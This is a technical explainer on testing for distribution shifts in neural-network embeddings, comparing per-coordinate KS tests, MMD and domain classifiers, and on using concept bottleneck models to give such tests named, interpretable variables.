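# Using concept bottleneck models to test for shifts in high-dimensional embeddings

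## Why a shift in an embedding is hard to explain

Machine-learning models are often used on data that differ from their training data. For example, a hospital may adopt a model trained on another hospital's patients, or a forum's users may turn to new subjects, and the model's accuracy may fall. Statisticians have good tools for detecting such differences, but explaining them is harder because most current models do not work with named properties. A neural network represents a text or an image as an *embedding*, which is a vector of numbers. Text embeddings usually contain 768 to 4,096 numbers, according to *LDIR* (2025), a paper on making embeddings easier to interpret. A statistical test can show that the embeddings of two datasets differ without describing how they differ. One way to describe the difference is to use a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts named properties of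 an input before it predicts anything else.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a toxicity classifier that illustrates the difficulty. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic. It represents each comment as 768 numbers. They compared its accuracy on comments that mention the female gender with its accuracy on all other comments. Each population in such a comparison is called a *domain*. The target domain is the population the analyst is worried about, here the comments that mention the female gender, and the source domain is the population it is compared with. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower in the target domain.

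### A small average drop and a large local one

A loss of 1.3 points in average accuracy can come from a much larger loss on a small part of the data, because the average weights each part by its size. Suppose one kind of comment makes up 5 percent of each domain. If accuracy on that kind fell by 26 points and accuracy on everything else stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 points. If the classifier did slightly better on the other comments, the loss on that kind could be even larger for the same drop in the average. In a medical example from Singh and colleagues, a model for predicting unplanned readmissions is right 85 percent of the time in one hospital and 83 percent in another. The model may do much worse for some group of patients, though few clinicians would worry about a two-point difference.

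The comments in the toxicity case come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets with realistic shifts. Its results show that a high average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some groups. A DistilBERT classifier reached 92.2 percent accuracy on average but 56.0 percent on the worst of 16 groups. Each group pairs one of eight identities that a comment may mention with one of two labels, toxic or non-toxic. On toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam, the classifier was right 57.4 percent of the time. Only 520 of the 133,782 test comments belong to this group, so getting all of them right would have raised the average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

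Whether a shift has harmed a group depends on how the group's accuracy differs between domains, since a group with low accuracy after the shift may have had equally low accuracy in the source domain. A *subgroup* here is a set of inputs that a rule selects from the inputs alone, such as "comments that mention both a politician and a religion", so the analyst can apply the same rule in both domains. In the test by Singh and colleagues, the analyst chooses in advance the smallest share of each domain that a subgroup must make up to be of interest, and a tolerance, which is the largest loss of accuracy to ignore. With both set at 5 percent, the test found evidence of a harmed subgroup behind the 1.3 points.

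Accuracy can fall because the inputs have changed or because the right answers have. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs differs between domains: the target may contain more political comments, which the classifier finds hard. In an *outcome shift*, the distribution of the outcome given the input differs: human raters may judge the same wording toxic in one domain and acceptable in the other. Write $\ell$ for the classifier's error on a comment (1 if wrong, 0 if right), $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ for its average error on comments with embedding $x$ in the source and in the target, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ for averages over each domain. The total change then splits exactly in two:

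$$E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell] = \big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]$$

The bracketed term measures the covariate shift, because it uses the source's error rates and changes only the mix of comments. The last term measures the outcome shift, because it uses the target's mix of comments and changes the error rates.

In a hypothetical example, a tenth of the comments in the source are political, and the classifier is right on 70 percent of those and 95 percent of the others, for an overall accuracy of 92.5 percent. If a fifth of the comments in the target are political, the covariate shift alone lowers accuracy to 90 percent. If raters in the target also judge political comments by a different standard, so that the classifier is right on only 65 percent of them, the outcome shift lowers accuracy by another point, to 89 percent. The distinction matters because adding political comments to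 the training data may correct the first loss, but correcting the second requires new labels.

### Telling a shift from chance

Two samples of comments will usually differ, even if they come from the same population. A *two-sample test* measures the difference between two samples and compares it with what chance would produce under the *null hypothesis* that both populations have the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 comments from each domain and finds politics in 100 of the source comments and 130 of the target comments. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.04.

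A *Type I error* is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. An analyst who rejects whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will make this error in at most about 5 percent of the cases where nothing has changed. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects when there is a real difference of a given size, and it grows with the sample size. If politics occurs in 10 percent of all source comments and 13 percent of all target comments, the test's power is about 10 percent with 100 comments sampled per domain, 56 percent with 1,000 and 95 percent with 3,000.

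People with statistical training often misread p-values and statistical significance. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, some of them statisticians, and found that many mistook the p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, or statistical significance for practical importance. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large p-value does not show that nothing has changed, because the same data would also be unremarkable under many other hypotheses. With 100 comments per domain, the analyst will usually miss the change in politics. A small p-value does not show that a change matters, since with a million comments per domain even a rise from 10.0 to 10.1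 percent gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* shows that ten independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, but this reduces the power to detect real shifts. With 1,000 comments per domain, the test for politics detects the rise from 10 to 13 percent about 56 percent of the time when it is the only test, about 18 percent of the time when it is one of 20, and about 3 percent of the time when it is one of 768.

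### Coordinates without names

An analyst could test each of the 768 numbers in the embedding and find that the 412th is significantly higher in the target, but would usually be unable to say what had changed in the comments, because a single coordinate need not correspond to a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks store features, observes that a network may store a feature along any direction in the embedding space, and that there is no reason to expect the axes to be special unless something in the network's design singles them out. Rotating every embedding $z$ and the final layer's weights $w$ by the same matrix $R$ leaves every prediction unchanged, since $(Rw)\cdot(Rz) = w\cdot z$. But the 412th coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones, so testing it may give a different answer for the same comments and the same classifier.

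Individual coordinates in trained networks carry some meaning of their own, so they are less arbitrary than this argument suggests. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared the original axes of many language models with randomly rotated ones. The original axes consistently matched other language models, recordings of human brain activity and interpretable linguistic features better than the rotated axes did. But a coordinate can match a linguistic feature better than a random direction would and still be a poor measure of it, so the analyst cannot use this finding to name what a given coordinate measures.

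The same problem affects subgroups. A test on embeddings can find that accuracy has fallen in a subgroup, but the rule that defines the subgroup is a formula in 768 unnamed numbers. Someone can read the affected comments and describe what they seem to share, as Singh and colleagues did with the help of a language model, but that description comes after the test and is not what the test examined. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an explanation added after a black-box method raises an alarm may not be faithful to the shift that triggered it. If the variables are named before the test begins, the explanation and the test use the same variables.

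### Named concepts as test variables

A *concept* is a property with a human name, such as "mentions politics", that an input has or lacks. A CBM first predicts concepts, then uses them to predict an outcome. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one part of the model takes a knee x-ray and predicts ten clinical properties, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another part uses only these ten predictions to predict how severe the arthritis is. The concepts form a bottleneck because all information about the outcome has to pass through them. Many recent CBMs predict concepts from an embedding of the input, so *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, treats the step from input to embedding and the step from embedding to concepts separately. The *concept predictor* performs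 the second step. It gives each concept a continuous *concept score*, which a threshold turns into a yes-or-no *concept label*.

Koh and colleagues built these models for interpretable prediction. A radiologist can see which findings led to a grade, and if an apparent bone spur is only an artifact of the image, she can correct that value and get a new grade. Testing for shifts requires only the predicted concepts, not the outcome predicted from them. In *Failing Conceptually* (2021), Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues trained complete CBMs on images of simple shapes but passed only the predicted concepts to their two-sample tests. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) used no outcome predictor. It scored photographs for the concept "indoors" and found significantly higher scores in ObjectNet, a set of pictures taken in people's homes, than in the standard collection ImageNet.

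A test for harmed subgroups requires knowing where the classifier under study makes errors. The CBM's own outcome predictor matters only if the CBM is the model whose accuracy has fallen. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) studies text embeddings made of answers to yes/no questions, which involve no outcome. Trained models act as concept predictors by predicting the answers to questions such as "Is it about politics?" from an ordinary embedding, and each answer becomes one coordinate of a new vector.

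Using the model for testing instead of prediction also changes what counts as a good concept. In prediction, a concept that strays somewhat from its name can be an advantage. Koh and colleagues describe training both parts of the model together, which lets it adjust its concepts to improve the final prediction. But a test reports the concept's name as its finding, so the report is false if the concept's meaning has drifted. To be useful as test variables, predicted concepts have to measure what they are named for in both domains and carry no other information, and the set of concepts has to include what changed.

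*Fidelity* is how closely a predicted concept matches the property it is named after. The analyst has to check it separately in the source and in the target, because a predictor can be accurate in one and not the other. For example, a predictor of "mentions politics" might be accurate in the source because it detects the names of a few male politicians. It would then miss much of the politics in target comments about women, and the test would falsely show a fall in political comments. Ordinary validation can miss this problem. Koh and colleagues warn that a predictor relying on a spurious correlation can still score well on a skewed validation set.

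*Leakage* is information in a concept score beyond the named concept. Suppose the score for "mentions politics" identifies political comments correctly but is also slightly higher for angry comments. If the target comments are angrier but no more political, the distribution of scores shifts, and the test attributes the change to politics. The accuracy of the yes-or-no labels may not reveal this, because scores can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

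*Coverage* is the extent to which the named concepts include the properties that changed or that matter to the classifier's performance. If sarcasm has become more common but no concept on the list relates to it, even perfect predictors will miss the change. A longer list helps only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a narrow measure is sensitive to the change the analyst expected but may miss others, while a broad one can catch more kinds of change but is less sensitive to each. The question sets of Oda and colleagues range from 213 general questions to 13,914 specific ones. Testing every question in the largest set with a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.0000036.

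## Testing the raw embedding dimensions

An analyst who has no list of concepts can test the embeddings directly. The data are two tables, one per domain, with a row for each comment or image and a column for each coordinate. The analyst can compare the coordinates one at a time, compare the distances between whole embeddings, or train a classifier to predict which domain an embedding came from.

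### One test per coordinate

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes the values of a single coordinate in the two samples. For any number $v$, let $F_0(v)$ be the share of source values that do not exceed $v$, and $F_1(v)$ the same share in the target. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_v |F_0(v) - F_1(v)|$$

This statistic responds to changes in the spread or shape of the values as well as in their average. With 1,000 inputs per domain, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 0.05 level. But an embedding with 768 coordinates requires 768 tests, so after a Bonferroni correction, at least one coordinate must show a gap of about 10 points for the result to be significant.

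A rejection means that at least one coordinate has a different distribution in the two domains. The analyst learns which coordinate it is but still has to work out what it measures.

KS tests on single coordinates also miss changes in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each equal +1 half the time and −1 half the time in both domains, but always agree in the source and always disagree in the target. The target's pairs of values never occur in the source, yet each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in simulated data streams where only the relation between the inputs and the label changed. The label was one of the tested variables, so a test of all variables together could detect the change. Separate KS tests missed every change in two of the five families of streams,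 while the tests that combined variables detected them all.

Testing each dimension separately can also raise alarms when little has changed. *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (Ayers, Ramanan and Khan, 2025) compared histograms of each hidden unit's values in three networks that classify handwritten digits. When the images' brightness was inverted, accuracy fell from about 90 percent to between 5 and 11 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of the units passed the test. But only 60 to 77 percent passed on ordinary test digits. One likely reason for this low pass rate is that the chi-squared formula treats the reference histogram as exact, although it comes from a sample of 500 values. Ignoring the sampling error roughly doubles the expected statistic when nothing has changed.

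### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all coordinates at once. It needs a *kernel* $\kappa$, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\kappa(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Analysts usually set the scale $\sigma$ from the median distance between points. For source embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and target embeddings $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$, the estimate is

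$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(x'_i, x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i, x'_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between two source embeddings, and the second is the average similarity between two target embeddings. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a source embedding and a target embedding. If the domains have the same distribution, the result is close to zero.

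To get a p-value, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the domain labels and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one, so the number of shuffles limits how small it can be. *CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark built from PubMed, Reddit and synthetic texts, compared the text embeddings of its three sources in this way. Every pair differed, with the same corrected p-value of 0.002997 (3/1001). This is the smallest value that 1,000 shuffles allow after correcting for three comparisons, so the p-values do not show which two sources differ most.

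With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A rejection therefore means that the embeddings differ, perhaps in their averages, their spread or the relations between coordinates. The test returns one number for the whole embedding, so the analyst does not learn which of these changed.

Computing MMD exactly requires comparing every pair of embeddings, which is slow for large samples. Pullu and colleagues used a faster approximation to test 11 variables in an online shop's table of 137.5 million rows. When they altered 5 to 10 percent of an artificial label's values, the approximation flagged 80 percent of the altered stretches and 3 percent of the unaltered ones. It was unreliable when they altered fewer than 0.6 percent.

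### A classifier that tells the domains apart

A *domain classifier* predicts whether an embedding comes from the source or the target. The analyst trains it on part of the data from both domains and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the domains have the same distribution and the held-out data contains equal numbers of embeddings from each, the expected accuracy is 50 percent. Significantly higher accuracy shows that the domains differ in a way the classifier has learned to use.

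A domain classifier can also rank the inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the target, but the analyst still has to examine the top-ranked inputs and guess what they have in common. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have had too little training data or an unsuitable design.

### A shift spread over 768 coordinates

The choice of test matters. For example, suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and the target mean differs from the source mean by 0.4 standard deviations along one direction. If this shift is spread evenly over all coordinates, each coordinate's mean moves by only $0.4/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.0144$.

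With 1,000 inputs per domain, the difference between two sample means has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.0447$. An analyst who knew the direction of the shift in advance could measure every embedding along it and get a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 8.9. A single coordinate has an expected z-score of about 0.32, while the Bonferroni-corrected threshold is almost 4. The chance that at least one of the 768 coordinates reaches this threshold is about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent when there is no shift.

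A simple joint test, which adds up the squares of all 768 z-scores, recovers part of the lost power. When nothing has changed, the sum has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 39. The shift raises the mean by $0.4^2 \times 1000/2 = 80$, however it is divided among the coordinates. The test rejects when the sum exceeds about 834, which happens about 63 percent of the time with this shift. It is weaker than the test along the known direction because it also adds the noise from 767 directions in which nothing has changed.

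A domain classifier has to learn the direction of the shift first. If it assigns each embedding to the domain with the nearer average and is trained on half of the data, it will be right on about 51.8 percent of the held-out embeddings, whereas the best possible classifier would be right on 57.9 percent.

| Test, with 1,000 inputs per domain | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|
| One test along the right direction, chosen in advance | nearly 100% |
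| One joint test of all 768 coordinates | about 63% |
| Domain classifier, half of the data used for training | about 30% |
| 768 separate tests with Bonferroni correction | about 9% |

MMD should perform about as well as the joint test here. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) points out that MMD with the kernel $x \cdot y$ is identical to an established statistic for comparing means. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) proves that MMD with a Gaussian kernel is also asymptotically optimal for detecting a difference in means when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, as in this example.

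Adding coordinates that carry no signal weakens the joint test. With 4,096 coordinates, the same shift and the same sample sizes, the joint test would detect the shift only about 22 percent of the time.

High dimension also affects which changes MMD can detect. In the example, the squared distance between two embeddings is typically about 1,536, with a standard deviation of only 78. The Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so the test mainly compares means and needs more data to detect a change in the relations between coordinates. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives the general theory, in which the detectable differences depend on how the sample size compares with the dimension.

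Real shifts are seldom as simple as the one in this example. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) compared populations of images and of scientific papers using 768-dimensional embeddings, and both the means and the covariances differed in every dataset. The example is also the worst case for separate tests, because it spreads the shift evenly across all the coordinates. If the whole shift were in one coordinate, that coordinate would have a z-score of about 8.9, and the separate tests would almost certainly detect it.

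### How the tests perform on images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), the best-known comparison of these tests, found less difference between them than the example suggests. The paper simulated shifts in two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), through changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing a class. It applied the tests to the raw pixels and to several shorter representations. With 1,000 target images, separate KS tests on the pixels detected 54 percent of the shifts, MMD 55 percent and the domain classifier 51 percent. With 100 images, the domain classifier detected only 21 percent.

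Separate tests could perform about as well as joint tests because many of these alterations visibly change individual pixels. The most successful method in the study applied separate KS tests to the ten class probabilities that an ordinary image classifier produces, and it detected 70 percent of the shifts with 1,000 images. With ten variables, the Bonferroni correction reduces power only slightly. Pullu and colleagues repeated some of the KS and MMD experiments, and their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average.

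Differences between the tests are larger when the target contains only one part of the source. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, studied such shifts in about 130,000 photographs of the retina. The source contained all kinds of patients and images, while the target contained only one subgroup, such as women or images of merely adequate quality. No single target image is unusual, so a search for outliers would find nothing. The shift can still affect a model's accuracy. A network that graded diabetic eye disease was right on 87 percent of all images but only 81 percent of those from Indian patients.

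They compared a domain classifier, MMD with a kernel learned from the images, and KS tests on the outputs of the grading network. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew new samples and tested at the 0.05 level. With 100 images per domain, the domain classifier detected the shift to lower-quality images every time, while MMD detected it 22 percent of the time and the KS tests 24 percent. The domain classifier detected the shift to female patients 78 percent of the time, and MMD detected it 6 percent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

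The domain classifier needed a lot of training data to work well. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) varied the size of the training set in a later version of the study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. With 1,000 training images, the classifier detected the shift to female patients no more often than chance, even when tested on 500 images per domain. It needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift 79 percent of the time. More training data also helps in the worked example. With 15,000 training embeddings per domain and the same 500 per domain held out, the chance of detection rises from about 30 to about 99 percent.

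Detecting a shift does not show that it has done harm. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a tumor-detection model that represents each tissue image as an embedding of 512 numbers. They compared images from two new hospitals, each with its own type of scanner, with images from three reference hospitals. At both new hospitals, the MMD was about 25 times its usual value within the reference data. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a random tumor image a higher score than a random normal image, fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. By Mahalanobis distance, the embeddings had shifted about twice as far at the hospital where performance improved. General shift tests do not measure harm to a subgroup, so Singh and colleagues developed a separate test for it.

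### Why coordinates lack stable meanings

In the worked example, the analyst could rotate the axes so that the first one points along the shift. The chance that one of the 768 separate tests detects the shift would then rise from about 9 percent to nearly 100 percent. The joint test and MMD with a Gaussian kernel would give the same results, because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

A coordinate can also combine several properties. Suppose an embedding of comments has two coordinates, and that the network stores politics and anger along the two diagonals:

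$$z_1 = \frac{\text{politics} + \text{anger}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\text{politics} - \text{anger}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If politics rises by 0.4, both coordinates rise by 0.28. If anger rises by 0.4 instead, $z_1$ again rises by 0.28 but $z_2$ falls by 0.28, so an analyst who looks only at $z_1$ cannot tell these changes apart. If both properties rise by 0.4, $z_1$ rises by 0.57 and $z_2$ does not change, even though both properties it depends on have changed. With two properties and two coordinates, a rotation would give each property its own coordinate, but no rotation can do this when a network stores more properties than it has coordinates.

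However, the earlier comparison with randomly rotated axes showed that the original axes carry some meaning. If a property that changes lies close to one axis, a separate test on that coordinate can be more powerful than a joint test.

In some language models, a few coordinates also have much larger values than the rest and can dominate the distances between embeddings. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 each have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate then contributes 54 percent of the average squared distance, so MMD depends heavily on it and may miss a shift in the others. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents this, but the test result then depends on the choice of axes again.

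One badly chosen variable can also spoil the separate tests. Pullu and colleagues found that KS tests on the online shop's table flagged every stretch of data, altered or not, because some columns behaved like identification numbers. An embedding has no column headings to help the analyst spot such a problem.

### The case for testing raw embeddings

The strongest argument for testing raw embeddings is that the analyst does not have to guess beforehand what might change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared MMD on embeddings with KS tests on the outputs of diagnostic models. With 250 mammography exams, the output tests detected 25 percent of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD detected at least 80 percent, whichever trained network produced the embeddings. The output tests also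 detected fewer than 5 percent of changes in the proportion of women among chest x-ray patients. They were better than MMD at detecting changes in disease prevalence, which directly affect a diagnostic model's outputs.

These results depend on the network that produces the embedding. Roschewitz and colleagues found large differences between networks, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations. Testing a raw embedding doesn't require anyone to name the changes, but it can detect only changes that affect the embedding.

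Some of these changes would be unlikely to appear on any list of visible properties. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but the domain classifier in the 2024 study learned to detect a change in the proportion of male and female patients. Rabanser and colleagues expected the official training and test sets of MNIST to have the same distribution, but they tested them and found a significant difference. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes. The average six in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while the average six in the test set was more open and centered. The difference did not noticeably harm a digit classifier. Once the researchers had seen it, they could describe it in words, and an analyst could use "leans to the right" as a named concept when testing new data.

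## Predicting named concepts from an embedding

Testing for a shift in a property such as "leans to the right" requires measuring that property on every input in both domains. A concept predictor learns to measure the property from inputs labeled with concepts, so what its scores mean depends on where those labels come from.

### From an embedding to concept labels

Written as formulas, a CBM is a chain of three functions: the network $f$ that produces the embedding $z$, the concept predictor $g$ that produces the vector of scores $s$, and the outcome predictor $h$ that produces the predicted outcome $\hat{y}$:

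$$z = f(x), \qquad s = g(z), \qquad \hat{y} = h(s)$$

Notation varies between papers. Koh and colleagues, for example, write $g$ for the whole step from input to concepts and $f$ for the step from concepts to outcome.

The simplest concept predictor is a separate logistic regression for each concept. Concept $j$ has a vector of weights $w_j$ and an intercept $b_j$, and its score is

$$s_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot z + b_j), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

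The number inside the brackets is the *logit*, which can take any value. The function $\sigma$ turns it into a score between 0 and 1.

For example, take a calmly worded insult to a senator, and suppose its embedding has only three coordinates, $z = (1.2, -0.5, 0.8)$. The logit for "mentions politics" is $2.0 \times 1.2 + (-1.0) \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.8 - 1.5 = 1.8$, which gives a score of 0.86. The other concepts work the same way:

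| Concept | Weights | Intercept | Logit | Score | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions politics | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | −1.5 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 1 (yes) |
| Mentions religion | (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) | −1.0 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0 (no) |
| Is angry | (−0.5, −1.0, 1.5) | −1.5 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0 (no) |

The analyst can now replace the three unnamed coordinates with either the three scores or the three labels.

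### Training the two predictors

Let $c_j$ be 1 if annotators found concept $j$ in an input and 0 if they did not. The *concept loss* for that input is

$$L_C = -\sum_j \big[c_j \log s_j + (1 - c_j)\log(1 - s_j)\big]$$

If annotators judged the insult political but neither religious nor angry, its concept loss is 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.77. Most of the loss comes from the anger score, which is too high. The *outcome loss* $L_Y$ measures the error of $\hat{y}$ in the same way, so for a toxic comment it is $-\log \hat{y}$.

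Koh and colleagues compared several ways of using these losses. *Independent training* fits $g$ to the concept labels and fits $h$ with the true concepts as input, so neither predictor uses the other's output during training. *Sequential training* fits $g$ the same way, then fits $h$ with $g$'s scores as input. *Joint training* fits both at once by minimizing $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the concept loss.

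Independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor, so the choice between them does not affect a test that uses only the concepts. Joint training can produce a different one. Suppose the insult is toxic and the outcome predictor for toxicity is $\hat{y} = \sigma(0.5\,s_{\text{politics}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{religion}} + 3\,s_{\text{anger}} - 1.5)$, which gives a prediction of 0.55. A small increase in the anger logit would lower the outcome loss by 0.33 per unit and raise the concept loss by 0.40 per unit. Training on this comment lowers the anger score when $\lambda = 1$, in line with the annotators' judgment, but raises it when $\lambda = 0.01$, because a higher anger score improves the toxicity prediction.

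Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for knee x-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for photographs of birds. On the birds, joint training got the species wrong 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 24.3 percent for sequential training, and its average concept error was no higher. But when they tried $\lambda = 0.01$ on the x-rays, the predicted concepts matched the annotated ones so poorly that replacing them with the true values made the model's predictions slightly worse. Better outcome predictions don't help a shift test, and joint training can cause leakage, so it is safer to train $g$ on concept labels alone.

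Accurate outcome predictions are also weak evidence that the concepts are good. If $g$ passes on its logits and both predictors are linear, together they form a single linear function from $z$ to the outcome, which may be almost the same whatever the concepts are. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings of letters as concepts, and their linear models still classified more than 85 percent of ImageNet100 images correctly. The analyst therefore has to check the concept predictions directly.

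Koh and colleagues adjusted the underlying image network while training it to predict concepts. An analyst explaining a shift in an existing embedding can't do this, because it would change the embedding. The analyst can instead use a *linear probe*, which predicts concepts from a network without changing it. Koh and colleagues' linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier had an average concept error of about 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for their CBMs. A network trained only to recognize species may not store every attribute in a form that a linear probe can use.

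### Fixing the predictor before the test

The analyst should fix the concept predictor and its thresholds before the test, using separate data. A shuffling test assumes that source and target inputs are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Because a fixed predictor applies the same function to every input, its predictions are then interchangeable too. Even an inaccurate predictor will not produce extra false alarms when nothing has changed, since its errors are equally likely in both samples.

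The assumption fails if the source sample in the test is also the predictor's training data. Suppose 10 percent of comments are political in both domains, and the predictor has memorized its training comments, so it labels exactly 10 percent of them political. On new comments, it detects only 70 percent of the political ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, so it labels 8.8 percent political. With 10,000 comments per domain, this difference gives a p-value of about 0.004, although nothing has changed. The analyst can avoid this problem by training the predictor on one part of the source data and using another part in the test.

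Adjusting the predictor after looking at the target can also cause false alarms. An analyst who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the largest difference has in effect run several tests, but the p-value accounts for only one.

### Labels from human annotators

Human annotation is the most direct source of concept labels, but it is expensive. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes for each of the 11,788 photographs in a bird dataset, or about 1.3 million labels. Radiologists had to label the ten properties of the knee x-rays.

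People also make mistakes when they label concepts. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". This removes many errors, but the label now describes the species rather than the individual bird. A predictor trained on such labels could do well by recognizing the species, and it might miss a change in plumage within a species.

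The labels do not have to come from the data under study. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took them from separate annotated datasets, using 50 pairs of images for each concept. They computed the images' embeddings and trained a linear classifier to separate those with the concept from those without it. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the *concept activation vector* $v_j$, which points from "absent" toward "present". The score for a new embedding is its projection onto this vector:

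$$s_j = \frac{z \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

This score is not a probability, so 0.5 has no special meaning as a threshold. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes an even simpler way to find the direction, which is to subtract the average embedding of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

The method needs few annotations. On the bird photographs, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many to reach similar accuracy. However, the method assumes that a concept corresponds to the same direction in the annotated images and in the data under study. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight dermatological concepts from one collection of skin images and used them to predict malignancy in another. The AUC was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The gap was larger on a third collection, where the AUC was 0.736 compared with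 0.821. The eight concepts may have left out something that mattered there, or their directions may have measured them less well. The outcome predictions alone are not enough to tell which.

### Labels from vision-language models

Many researchers now use *surrogate labels*, which come from another model instead of a human annotator. According to the survey by Knab and colleagues, CBMs increasingly rely on pretrained models to propose and detect concepts. More than 80 percent of the surveyed papers work only with images, for which the usual pretrained model is CLIP. CLIP's image and text encoders map into the same embedding space, so an image should lie close to a phrase that describes it.

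If the embedding comes from CLIP's image encoder, the analyst can use the text embedding of a phrase such as "stripes" as the concept vector, without any labeled images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 83 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way with 206 phrases, compared with 78 percent for 170 concepts learned from labeled images. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialized concepts, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in a mole.

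*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to embeddings from any image network. A language model lists candidate concepts, and CLIP measures the similarity between every training image and every concept. The method then trains a linear layer on the network's embedding to produce a score for each concept that rises and falls with CLIP's similarities. It measures how well the scores match the similarities by standardizing both, cubing them and computing their cosine similarity. Cubing gives clear examples most of the influence, since an image three standard deviations above the average counts as 27 and an image one above counts as 1. The method drops any concept whose match on held-out images is below 0.45.

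This takes little human effort. Oikarinen and colleagues built a model with 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, and their training runs took from a few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor. But the 0.45 cutoff applies to agreement with CLIP, so a concept can pass even if CLIP is wrong about it. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's concept accuracy was only 24 percent on 312 difficult concepts.

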